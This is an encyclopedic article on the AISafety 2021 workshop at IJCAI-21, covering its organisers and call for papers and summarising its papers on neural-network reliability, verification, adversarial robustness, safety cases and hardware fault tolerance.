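# AISafety 2021, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety at IJCAI-21

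## What was AISafety 2021, who ran it and how did it work?

AISafety 2021 was an academic workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence, held online on 19 and 20 August 2021 as part of the 30th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Its proceedings contain 18 papers. Most cover the kinds of systems companies were already building, such as image classifiers and driving software, and how an engineer could tell whether such a system is safe to use. A few, several of them by the same author, discuss whether people could control machines far more capable than those of 2021.

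IJCAI covers all of AI research and is the oldest AI conference in the world, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a report from Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik. Researchers present reviewed papers in the main programme. Smaller groups run workshops alongside it on single subjects, each with its own call for papers and reviewers. A workshop paper usually counts for less than a main-programme paper, and many authors use workshops to try out unfinished work.

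Montreal was the host city in 2021, but the whole conference ran online from 19 to 26 August, during the second summer of the COVID-19 pandemic, as AIhub's *What's coming up at #IJCAI2021?* (2021) announced the day before it opened. IJCAI's *Workshops* lists AISafety as entry 36 of 38 and gives its hours as 8:00 to 14:00 Montreal time on both days, which was 14:00 to 20:00 in Brussels and 20:00 to 2:00 in Hong Kong. Most of the other workshops started at 10:00 or later, so the early start presumably suited the organisers, six of whom worked in Europe.

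The workshop also had competition. On 19 August alone, it overlapped with workshops on the safety and security of deep learning, robust autonomy "in the wild", deceptive AI and the adverse impacts of AI, so a new paper on fooling a neural network had at least two obvious venues.

### The series from 2019 to 2024

AISafety 2021 was the third AISafety workshop. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the editions from 2019 to 2023 under *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, and the organisers' preface gives the details for 2024.

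| Edition | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11–12 August 2019 | Macao |
| 2020 | January 2021 | Online (host city Yokohama) |
| 2021 | 19–20 August 2021 | Online (host city Montreal) |
| 2022 | 24–25 July 2022 | Vienna |
| 2023 | 21–22 August 2023 | Macao, jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | 4 August 2024 | Jeju, South Korea |

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a sponsor from outside engineering, supported the first edition, according to CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*. The centre studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation.

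Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020), in *The IJCAI-PRICAI-20 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AISafety 2020)*, date the second edition to January 2021, despite its name. The workshop moved with its conference, which had been postponed from 2020. So two AISafety workshops took place in 2021, about seven months apart, and only the August one is AISafety 2021.

By 2023 the organisers had ruled out remote attendance. They wrote in their call for papers, EasyChair's *AISafety 2023* (EasyChair is a website that conferences use to collect submissions), that the workshop "MUST be conducted as an IN-PERSON-ONLY event". That year's partner workshop dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a system will sometimes try something harmful as it learns.

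The 2024 edition was a one-day workshop, for which the committee accepted 8 of 11 submissions (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*). The 2021 proceedings contain more papers than the 2024 workshop received.

The Jeju workshop seems to have been the last. IJCAI finally met in Montreal in August 2025, but AISafety is not on its workshop schedule for that year or on its list for Bremen in August 2026. Interest in the subject continued, and the Bremen list has separate workshops on safe AI agents, robust generative AI, the safety of AI-generated content and safe physical AI, as well as a two-day European workshop on trustworthy AI.

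### The nine organisers

Nine people ran the 2021 workshop and edited its proceedings. They included researchers concerned with the safety of brake controllers and others concerned with human extinction, two groups that seldom served on the same committee at the time.

The largest group came from engineering. John McDermid of the University of York had spent decades on the safety of software in aircraft and other critical systems. Gabriel Pedroza worked at CEA LIST, the digital-systems institute of the French atomic energy commission. Huáscar Espinoza had also worked there, but by August 2021 he was at ECSEL JU in Belgium, a partnership between the European Union and industry that funds electronics research. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, the American defence and aerospace manufacturer, was the only one of the nine who worked for a company.

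Three of the organisers came from AI research. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool studies how to verify neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within given bounds. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València studies how to measure the abilities of AI systems, and Xin Cynthia Chen was at the University of Hong Kong. The last two came from institutions concerned with catastrophic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was at the University of Cambridge, where he helped to lead the existential-risk centre that had sponsored the first edition. Richard Mallah was at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

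All nine organisers except Pedroza had also run the 2020 edition. Pedroza became the first-named editor the following year, when *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Vienna edition. Everyone from the 2021 team except Ó hÉigeartaigh was still an editor then. In 2023, five of those eight moved to a steering committee, while Pedroza, Huang and Chen continued organising with two new colleagues.

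### The difference from SafeAI 2021

The submission figures that a search for AISafety 2021 soon turns up are for SafeAI 2021, which belongs to a separate workshop series at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) reported that SafeAI received 44 submissions and accepted 13 full papers.

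AISafety 2021 and SafeAI 2021 are easy to confuse. Both series began in 2019 and held their third editions online in 2021, in SafeAI's case explicitly because of COVID-19. The titles of the two prefaces differ by little more than the name of the host conference. All eight organisers of SafeAI 2021 were also among the nine organisers of AISafety 2021, and the two workshops' lists of guiding questions are nearly the same.

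The two events also shared speakers. According to SafeAI's programme, Christophe Gabreau of Airbus gave its keynote with Béatrice Pesquet-Popescu and Fateh Kaakai of Thales. These three also wrote most of the paper on aviation standards that appeared at AISafety in August. The reliable way to tell the events apart is by date and host, since SafeAI 2021 ran for one day, 8 February, at AAAI, and AISafety 2021 ran for two days in August at IJCAI.

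Between January and August 2021, the same eight people put on three workshops on AI safety: the delayed AISafety 2020, SafeAI 2021 and AISafety 2021. All three drew on much the same community of authors and reviewers, so it is reasonable to read the 18 papers from August as a portion of that community's work rather than as the year's best work on the subject.

### The call for papers

The organisers opened their call, EasyChair's *AISafety 2021*, by stating that people were gradually leaving the control loop of machines that learn. They wrote that the "technical foundations and assumptions" of traditional safety engineering are inadequate once the machines act in the physical world with growing autonomy.

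Safety engineering is the discipline of finding a system's hazards and reducing their risk to a level that society accepts. In its classic form, an engineer lists what could go wrong, derives requirements for each component from that list, and checks every component against its requirements. This depends on somebody being able to write down what the component should do, which is tedious but possible for a valve controller. Nobody can write a complete rule for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, which is why developers train a neural network on examples to recognise them. Engineers cannot check such a network by reading its code, because millions of numbers set during training determine its behaviour. Good test results are evidence only about data that resemble the test data.

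The call contains no worked example of this kind, only an assertion of the inadequacy. A sceptic could fairly reply that engineers have long dealt with components they could not fully specify, including human operators. The papers on certification are the place to look for an answer.

The organisers' other opening claim was that research on the safety of present-day systems must connect with research on future ones, "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's. This was the less conventional of the two claims, because many engineers in 2021 regarded AGI as a distraction, and many people who worried about AGI thought problems such as car perception were for others to solve.

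The call then listed ten questions. Several were practical: how to build trustworthy AI software architectures, what can be learned from industry experience, where existing safety methods leave gaps, and how to make interaction between people and automated decision systems safe. Others concerned how to evaluate AI safety and how a system's capability and generality affect the risk it poses. Another was whether engineers need to specify a "bounded morality" for their systems. The call does not define the phrase, which presumably means a limited set of ethical rules for a limited job.

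The list of topics, 18 of them, runs from the near to the far end of the field:

- certification and safety standards, along with legal liability
- runtime monitoring, in which a second mechanism watches the system while it works
- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it to care
- reward hacking, in which a system collects a high reward without doing the task that its designers had in mind
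- corrigibility and interruptibility, the properties of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly

The AISafety 2021 call for papers covered certification, a term used by aviation authorities, as well as reward hacking and corrigibility, which come from the literature on advanced AI. Few calls for papers at the time included both kinds of topic.

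The call does not mention language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, the model that first drew wide attention to them, a year earlier. The community around this workshop still thought of AI mainly as systems for perception, classification and control. The 2023 call repeats the text almost word for word but omits the question on bounded morality. The 2024 list restores that question and adds only one new one, on how to safeguard generative AI and large language models.

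### Submission, review and sessions

Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages or a position paper of four to six pages, which argues for a view and need not report new results. They could also propose a talk with a one-page abstract. Papers were due on 10 May 2021. The 2020 call on EasyChair had also included short position papers for the "AI Safety Landscape", the organisers' project to map the field, but this category was gone in 2021.

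Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. The review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers knew the authors' names but stayed anonymous themselves. This gives well-known researchers some advantage in a small field, which the organisers partly offset by letting authors submit anonymously. They also welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected, and invited authors to attach the rejection reviews. This is sensible for a workshop, and some of the submissions were probably such papers.

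The call, the conference's workshop list and the proceedings' contents page do not name the keynote or invited speakers at the August 2021 workshop or give the number of submissions.

They do not describe the sessions either, but AISafety 2021 probably followed the same format as two events that the same people ran before and after it. At SafeAI in February 2021, each presenter had ten minutes, a discussant then critically reviewed the session's papers, and a group debate followed. Pedroza and colleagues describe the 2024 edition of AISafety in almost the same words.

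### The proceedings

The papers appeared as volume 2916 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings (CEUR-WS), a free online publisher that many computer-science workshops use. Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021*, record that Chen submitted the volume on 20 July and that it was published on 28 July, three weeks before the workshop. In the preface, *The IJCAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2021)*, Espinoza, Pedroza and colleagues (2021) "summarize" the workshop, although it had not yet taken place. The published papers also could not take into account any objections the discussants raised in August.

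The table of contents in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* lists eleven papers in four sessions and seven as posters. The opening session, on the "trustworthiness of knowledge-based AI", had two papers. One is about how to assign responsibility when a team of artificial agents fails at a task. The other argues that ambiguity in human language is a cause of AI failures. This ambiguity can affect a system's specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. If the specification is wrong, the system can meet it perfectly and still do harm. Alignment is the closely related task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend rather than what they wrote down.

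The next session had three papers on robustness, meaning how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed or unusual. One is about estimating the reliability of an image classifier in actual use, another is about a method that draws on topology (the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending), and the third is about whether a group of differing networks is more robust than a single network.

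Three more papers made up a session on perception and adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack deliberately makes small changes to an input so that a model gets it wrong. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make a model label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Two of the papers study such attacks. The third presents a collection of road scenes for testing the vision of self-driving cars, which are difficult even though nobody has tampered with them.

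The last session also had three papers, on qualification and certification. Its central idea is the assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case for a driverless shuttle might start from the claim that it will not hit pedestrians on a given route, split this into smaller claims about its sensors, software and brakes, and attach test results or analyses to each. One paper is a step towards such a case for networks running on faulty hardware, another is about which standards of acceptable risk the argument should use, and the third reports on the aviation standards.

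The posters cover the most varied topics in the volume. One is about distributional shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, as when a car that learned to drive in California first encounters snow. Another presents a way to verify a simplified kind of neural network. A third is about making autonomous software accountable, and a fourth is about defending science against AI-made deception. The remaining three are about the control and nature of more capable AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote or co-wrote all of them. He also co-wrote the paper on ambiguous language, so he contributed to four of the 18 papers.

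Topics at the far end of the call's range did get papers, but these came largely from one person and were mostly posters. No title includes reward hacking, corrigibility or scalable oversight, although the organisers had asked for all three by name.

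## How did the papers measure and improve the robustness of neural networks?

Eight of the workshop's 18 papers are about how neural networks behave when their inputs are disturbed, adversarial or unfamiliar. One of them, which won the best paper award, is about how often a classifier will be wrong once people start using it.

### The best paper and the operational profile

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test error, the share of a test set that it gets wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, pointed out that this works only if the test set has the same mix of inputs as actual use. It often doesn't, because developers tend to collect plenty of examples of every category, while in use some categories are far more common than others. A test set also leaves out the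 many slight variations on each image, and neural networks often fail on these.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that a network will mislabel the next input it receives in use. This probability depends on the operational profile, which is how likely each kind of input is to occur in use, so the same network can be reliable in one job and unreliable in another.

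The idea is old in software engineering. A short companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), cites a finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Finding and fixing such bugs does very little for the software's users.

Heriot-Watt University announced the award, which its researchers shared with colleagues at the University of Liverpool and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One of the winners, Xiaowei Huang, also helped organise the workshop.

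### How the calculation works

The method starts by dividing all possible inputs into cells, which must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues relied on an earlier observation that images of different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance. They estimated this distance from the closest pair of differently labelled examples in their data and made the cells slightly smaller than that.

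They then estimated the probability of each cell using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps together, so that regions with many inputs get a high probability. This assumes that the recorded inputs are a fair sample of future use. The inputs need no labels, so an engineer could also take them from an earlier product or a simulation.

The third step estimates the error rate in each cell by drawing inputs from it uniformly at random and counting the wrong answers. This requires knowing the right answer, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. If a cell contains labelled examples, the method uses their label. If their labels conflict, it assumes the worst and sets the error rate to 1. Many cells contain no examples, so the method takes a majority vote among the network's own predictions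 there, assuming that the network does better than chance everywhere.

Finally, the method multiplies each cell's error rate, λᵢ, by its probability in use, Opᵢ, and adds up the results:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Both factors are estimates, so the total is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues treated all the estimates as independent, combined their variances, and derived an upper limit on the true value at a confidence level such as 97.5%.

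An invented example with only three cells shows how much the profile matters.

| Cell | Error rate | Probability in first use | Contribution | Probability in second use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.7 | 0.0700 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0127 | 1 | 0.0721 |

The network gets about 13 inputs in 1,000 wrong in the first use and about 72 in the second. The same network is therefore over five times more likely to make an error in the second use. The plain average of the three error rates is 0.037, or 37 in 1,000, which is too high for the first use and too low for the second.

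### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets and two standard image collections. The first artificial dataset came from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, Siemens's railway and transport business. Its points lie in a square, and each belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The image collections were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

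| Dataset | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimated misclassification per input | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | none |

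Weighting by the profile made the figure for the Siemens data worse than the plain average, because most inputs fell near the border between the two classes, where the network made most of its errors. On MNIST, the weighting improved the figure, cutting it by two thirds.

The estimate is higher than the test error for both image collections, and nearly three times higher for CIFAR-10. If the estimates are right, anyone who relied on the test error would have trusted these networks too much.

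The results on the artificial datasets are harder to interpret because the estimates are far below the test error. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the robustness of the networks, but the voting rule is probably also part of the reason. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote adopts the wrong label and the method records almost no errors. The gap is widest for the sparse dataset, as one would expect if this were happening. The paper acknowledges that the rule fails in regions where a network does worse than chance, and suggests paying people to label them.

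The upper bounds look tight, but they account only for estimation noise, not for the chance that an assumption is false. The published variances also fit the bounds only if they are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens data would be about 0.88%, not 0.49%.

### The trouble with images

The Siemens points have two coordinates, so 250 × 250 cells cover the whole square. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits.

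To handle images, Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to compress each one into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells, ranked the cells by probability, and tested only the top 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds a cell, the CIFAR-10 run takes about 43 hours of computing. The borrowed technique for measuring error rates in images did not provide a variance, so they gave no confidence bound for either dataset. The method therefore lost its statistical guarantee on the kind of data that a real product would use. They acknowledged this and listed learning the profile of high-dimensional inputs as an unsolved problem.

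Several of the same researchers extended the method in a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They replaced the top-ranked cells with a random sample of regions around the recorded images, weighted by the profile. This gave them confidence bounds for image data, although they had to assume that the errors in the individual estimates were negligible. The sample also leaves out every region from which no image had been collected. They added templates for using the resulting reliability figure in an assurance case.

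They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs. Adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered images to the training data, had lowered the estimated probability of misclassification on CIFAR-10, even though the test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the ground vehicle, however, average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss of that size can make a system less reliable overall, which measuring robustness alone would not show.

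### Proving that a network cannot fail nearby

Random sampling can miss a rare error. Formal verification avoids this because a proof covers every input in a given set. For example, it can show that changing an image by less than a certain amount never alters the label the network gives it. Zhao and colleagues noted that such proofs could replace sampling inside their cells, but the computing time they require grows very quickly with the size of the network.

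Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, the online version of their 2021 workshop poster, looked at networks that are simpler to verify. In a binarized network, every weight and every neuron's output is either +1 or −1. The two Stanford researchers gave each neuron a switch, β, that is either 0 or 1, and wrote the neuron as a set of linear constraints:

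output = 1 − 2β, and lβ ≤ weighted sum ≤ u(1 − β)

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values that the neuron's weighted sum can take. If β is 0, the sum cannot be negative and the output is +1. If β is 1, the sum cannot be positive and the output is −1. Standard optimisation software then searches the allowed set for a counterexample, which is an input that produces a forbidden output. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved.

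On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, the average check took 0.22 seconds for the binarized network and 5.47 seconds for an ordinary one. But the researchers could verify fewer of the test images for the binarized network, 88.2% compared with 94.3%. With changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 61.8% and 80.7%.

Their second test was a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions, where they reported a roughly twentyfold speedup. That figure compares a binarized network that violated the safety property with an ordinary one that satisfied it, and a search can stop as soon as it finds a violation. Checking the binarized network that did satisfy the property took 5.73 seconds, compared with 41.44 seconds for the ordinary one, about a sevenfold speedup.

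The approach is still in use and still hard to scale. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, traced much of the difficulty to constraints of the kind shown above, which become very loose when the software temporarily lets β take values between 0 and 1. Tightening the formulation let them verify networks against larger disturbances within a limited time. They measured robustness by repeating the check for many inputs, without accounting for how often each input occurs in use. As in 2021, the number of verified images therefore did not measure reliability.

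### Attacks on classifiers and on estimates

An operational profile helps little against an attacker, who picks the inputs on which the network fails, however rare they are. Zhao and colleagues left attackers out of their companion paper because nobody can say how likely an attacker is to choose a given input.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, studied why adversarial images cause errors in neural networks. They compared an attack that changes a few pixels strongly with one that changes all pixels slightly. For each altered image, they mapped the network's "attention", meaning the parts of the image that most influenced its output. The few-pixel attack moved attention towards the altered pixels or away from them. The other attack spread it out around the object, and the later layers responded less to the features of the correct class.

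If attacks work in such different ways, a defence against one may not stop the other, which matches what researchers had found in practice. But the only evidence is example pictures from one network trained on CIFAR-10, with no count of how often each pattern occurs. Kotyan and Vargas wrote that the distortion "proves" that attacks divert attention, but the map and the network's answer change together, so the pictures don't show which change caused the other.

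Most research on attacks concerned classifiers, although many safety-critical networks estimate a quantity such as a distance or a speed. Gupta, Pesquet and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on these networks in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but an estimate has no such threshold, so they measured an attack by how far it could shift the estimate. They calculated this from the network's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, and showed that the resulting input changes made the estimates worse. The method requires full access to the network, which suits its purpose of helping engineers test their own designs.

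### Strange roads and changed warehouses

Neural networks can misread road scenes even when no attacker has altered them. In *Coyote*, Gupta, Ullah and Madden (2021) collected 894 photographs that they expected image-recognition systems to get wrong, though people understand them easily. The photographs have over 1,700 labels in six broad categories. Two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, reached only 49% and 52% accuracy.

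The researchers chose the photographs because they were difficult, so these figures do not mean that a car would misread half of what it met on the road. The collection is good for finding weaknesses, but to estimate the error rate in ordinary driving, an engineer would also need to know how often each kind of scene occurs. The same is true of the later and larger *CODA* dataset, which contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each. Standard detectors scored no more than 12.8% on a measure of how many of these objects they found.

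A system trained by reinforcement learning chooses an action in every situation, including ones unlike anything in its training. The poster *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) proposes sorting these differences from training by the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. The parts are the possible states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the distribution of starting states.

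Haider and colleagues used the example of a driverless vehicle in a warehouse. An unusual starting position affects only the last of these parts, while workers who get in the vehicle's way affect two. They found that each of their seven hazards affected only one or two parts, and argued that this makes hazards easier to isolate and handle. The poster reports no experiment and leaves detecting the changes as a separate problem, which is arguably harder because a vehicle cannot respond to a change that its software has not detected.

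### Two attempts at sturdier networks

In *Towards Robust Perception using Topological Invariants*, Huawei researchers Banerjee, Liu and Ke (2021) wanted a segmentation network trained on street scenes in good weather to keep working in bad weather. Segmentation means assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The researchers reasoned that fog changes the colours and textures in an image far more than the overall shapes.

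The researchers captured shape with persistent homology, a technique from topology. It treats a grey image as a landscape, with brightness as height, and tracks what happens as water rises over it. Pools appear and merge, and rings of water form and fill in. Features that last through a large rise in the water are probably real shapes, and brief ones are probably noise. The researchers trained two linked copies of a standard segmentation network, with terms added to the training objective to favour lasting features and penalise brief ones.

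They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and tested them on Swiss scenes in bad conditions. The scores below are intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

| Conditions | Standard network | With topological training |
|---|---|---|
| Good weather | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Fog | 0.674 | 0.739 |
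| Rain | 0.682 | 0.740 |
| Snow | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Night | 0.721 | 0.719 |

The new training helped in fog, rain and snow but not at night. Most of the gain also appeared in good weather, so the method improved the network in general and made it only somewhat more robust. The paper gives two scores for the standard network on Cityscapes, 0.746 and 0.784, and doesn't explain the difference. That difference is large compared with the gains of 0.05 to 0.07, so repeated runs are needed before trusting the details.

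A more common way to gain robustness is an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the developer combines. The usual explanation for why ensembles work is that diverse members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In *Measuring Ensemble Diversity and its Effects on Model Robustness*, Heidemann, Schwaiger and Roscher (2021) tested whether developers can use diversity to pick a good ensemble. For each task, they trained 20 networks and compared all 15,504 possible groups of five. They scored each group on how well it handled corrupted images, recognised inputs unlike the training data, and estimated its own uncertainty.

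Groups of networks trained in exactly the same way differed considerably, especially in how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs, so choosing the members well could help. But choosing them by any of the diversity measures seldom beat choosing the most accurate ones. This was the most carefully designed of the workshop's robustness experiments. Later work found that, for large networks, training the members to disagree also tends to reduce each member's accuracy by more than the group gains.

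Researchers still study diversity in ensembles as a defence against attacks. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025) breaks diversity down mathematically into components and presents a training method that increases two of them at once. The work is motivated by the problem that small changes to inputs can easily cause models to make errors, including in medicine, finance and driving.

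## How can a system with a learned component be shown to be safe enough?

To show that a system is safe enough to use, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then argue, with evidence, that the system stays below that level. A low error rate is not enough by itself. In the workshop's session on certification, five researchers from Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, asked how to build this kind of argument, called an assurance case, when part of the system is a neural network.

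### What counts as acceptable risk

Earlier proposals often broke the system's safety requirements down into requirements for the learned component and argued that it met each one. Another common approach was to list the known weaknesses of neural networks and give a countermeasure for each. The Fraunhofer researchers objected that nobody can show that either list is complete or knows how much of each countermeasure is enough. Their example was neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. There is no evidence on what level of coverage makes a network safe for a particular job, so 95% coverage shows only that the tests were thorough in one respect.

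They thought the trouble came from leaving the criterion for acceptable risk unstated, or from mixing several criteria. They proposed splitting the safety case near the top into two claims, each with its own argument.

One claim is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Developers must keep adding safety measures as long as these reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. The standard rises as technology improves, which suits a field that changes quickly. But the best system that anyone can reasonably build may still be too dangerous. The researchers mentioned sign-recognition software that misreads about one stop sign in 200, which could be the best available and still be unfit to drive a car.

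The case therefore also needs a claim that the system meets a fixed numerical target. Safety engineers have several ways of setting one:

- minimum endogenous mortality, under which a product may add very little to the death rate that people already face
- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new technical system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones
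- positive risk balance, under which a machine must do less harm than the people who do the job now

The mortality criterion leads to failure rates so low that a learned component may never reach them. GAMAB requires comparison with an earlier system, but often there isn't one, because developers tend to use AI for jobs that no earlier machine could do. Positive risk balance is easier to apply and usually less strict, but it relies on averages, so a machine could meet it by causing fewer accidents overall while causing more among some group of people.

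### A robot that reads gestures

The researchers worked through part of a safety case for a mobile robot that carries goods around a factory. Existing driverless vehicles do this safely without AI, but they are inflexible. A forklift driver watches people's eyes and hands to see whether they are giving way. To work as smoothly, a robot needs a network that does the same. The network's most dangerous mistake is to detect a signal that nobody gave, and the target is to limit this to at most one in N cases.

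They then assigned each phase of development to the claim that it supports.

| Phase | Work on the robot | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the task and the conditions of use, and set N | Both |
| Construction | Train the network, and keep trying new settings while they bring reasonable gains | ALARP |
| Analysis | Look for weaknesses on separate data and go back to construction | ALARP |
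| Testing | Count the false detections on fresh, representative data | Numerical target |
| Operation | Watch for conditions outside the specification and collect data for improvements | Both |

Analysis and testing can involve the same measurements, but developers use the analysis results to improve the network, so those results make it look better than it is. Only data not used in development can support the numerical claim.

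A test is also only a sample, so the case must state how confident the developers are. The researchers suggested, for example, allowing a 0.0001 chance of concluding that the robot meets the target when it does not. They did not choose a value for N. If N were 1,000, ordinary statistics would require 9,206 independent trials with no false detections, and if N were a million, about 9.2 million. Even a network ten times better than the target of one in 1,000 would fail the 9,206-trial test about 60% of the time. To pass reliably, developers would have to beat the target by a wider margin or run a longer test that allows a few errors.

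The reliability estimate that won the workshop's best paper award is one possible source of evidence for the numerical claim. Four of the five Fraunhofer researchers also strengthened the numerical side of the argument in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), which combines test results with figures for the quality of the test data and for how often the system stays within its intended conditions. These added figures matter for strict targets, because test results alone cannot support a claim of one error in 1,000 if the robot spends 1% of its time in conditions that the tests did not cover.

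Both kinds of criterion are still used for much more general systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for frontier and agentic AI, some based on a threshold of acceptable risk and others on the extra risk that a system adds to a baseline.

### One flipped bit

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) gives test results, which the factory case lacks, but for a much narrower hazard. The researchers, from Intel and the University of British Columbia, studied soft errors, in which cosmic radiation or electrical leakage flips a bit in a computer's memory without damaging the chip. Some memory corrects single flips automatically, but this takes extra computing time and chip area, and it usually cannot repair several flips at once.

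A single bit flip can do a lot of damage because of how computers store numbers. The standard 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and 23 for the remaining digits. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so for 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, the exponent bits hold 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the second instead gives about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero and usually harmless.

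Nearly all the weights in the networks that Geissler and colleagues examined were close to zero, so their top exponent bit was always 0, and flipping it always produced a huge number. Later layers multiply and add this number until it outweighs everything else. In one demonstration, a small network misclassified a handwritten 0 as a 7.

The defence is activation range supervision, which doesn't require retraining the network. Before the network goes into use, engineers run many images through it and record the smallest and largest activations (the values a layer passes on) for each protected layer. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the largest values were between 1 and 45 depending on the layer, so a value near 10³⁸ stands out. During use, added layers check every activation against the recorded range. A value outside the range indicates a fault, and the software replaces it with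 a harmless one.

Geissler and colleagues tested three classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the ranges from 143,000 of its training images. To measure detection, they flipped one random bit per image, in either a stored weight or an activation.

| Network | Place of the fault | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers detected | Alarms with a wrong answer |
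|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 1.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 2.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 1.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | Weight | 2.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Activation | 1.3% | 99.4% | 91.3% |

The last column leaves out runs that ended in infinite or undefined numbers. The rates in the third column are low because flipping most bits rarely changes the network's answer. Only one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, but those flips caused almost all the wrong answers from weight faults. More than half of the flips of that bit therefore changed the answer.

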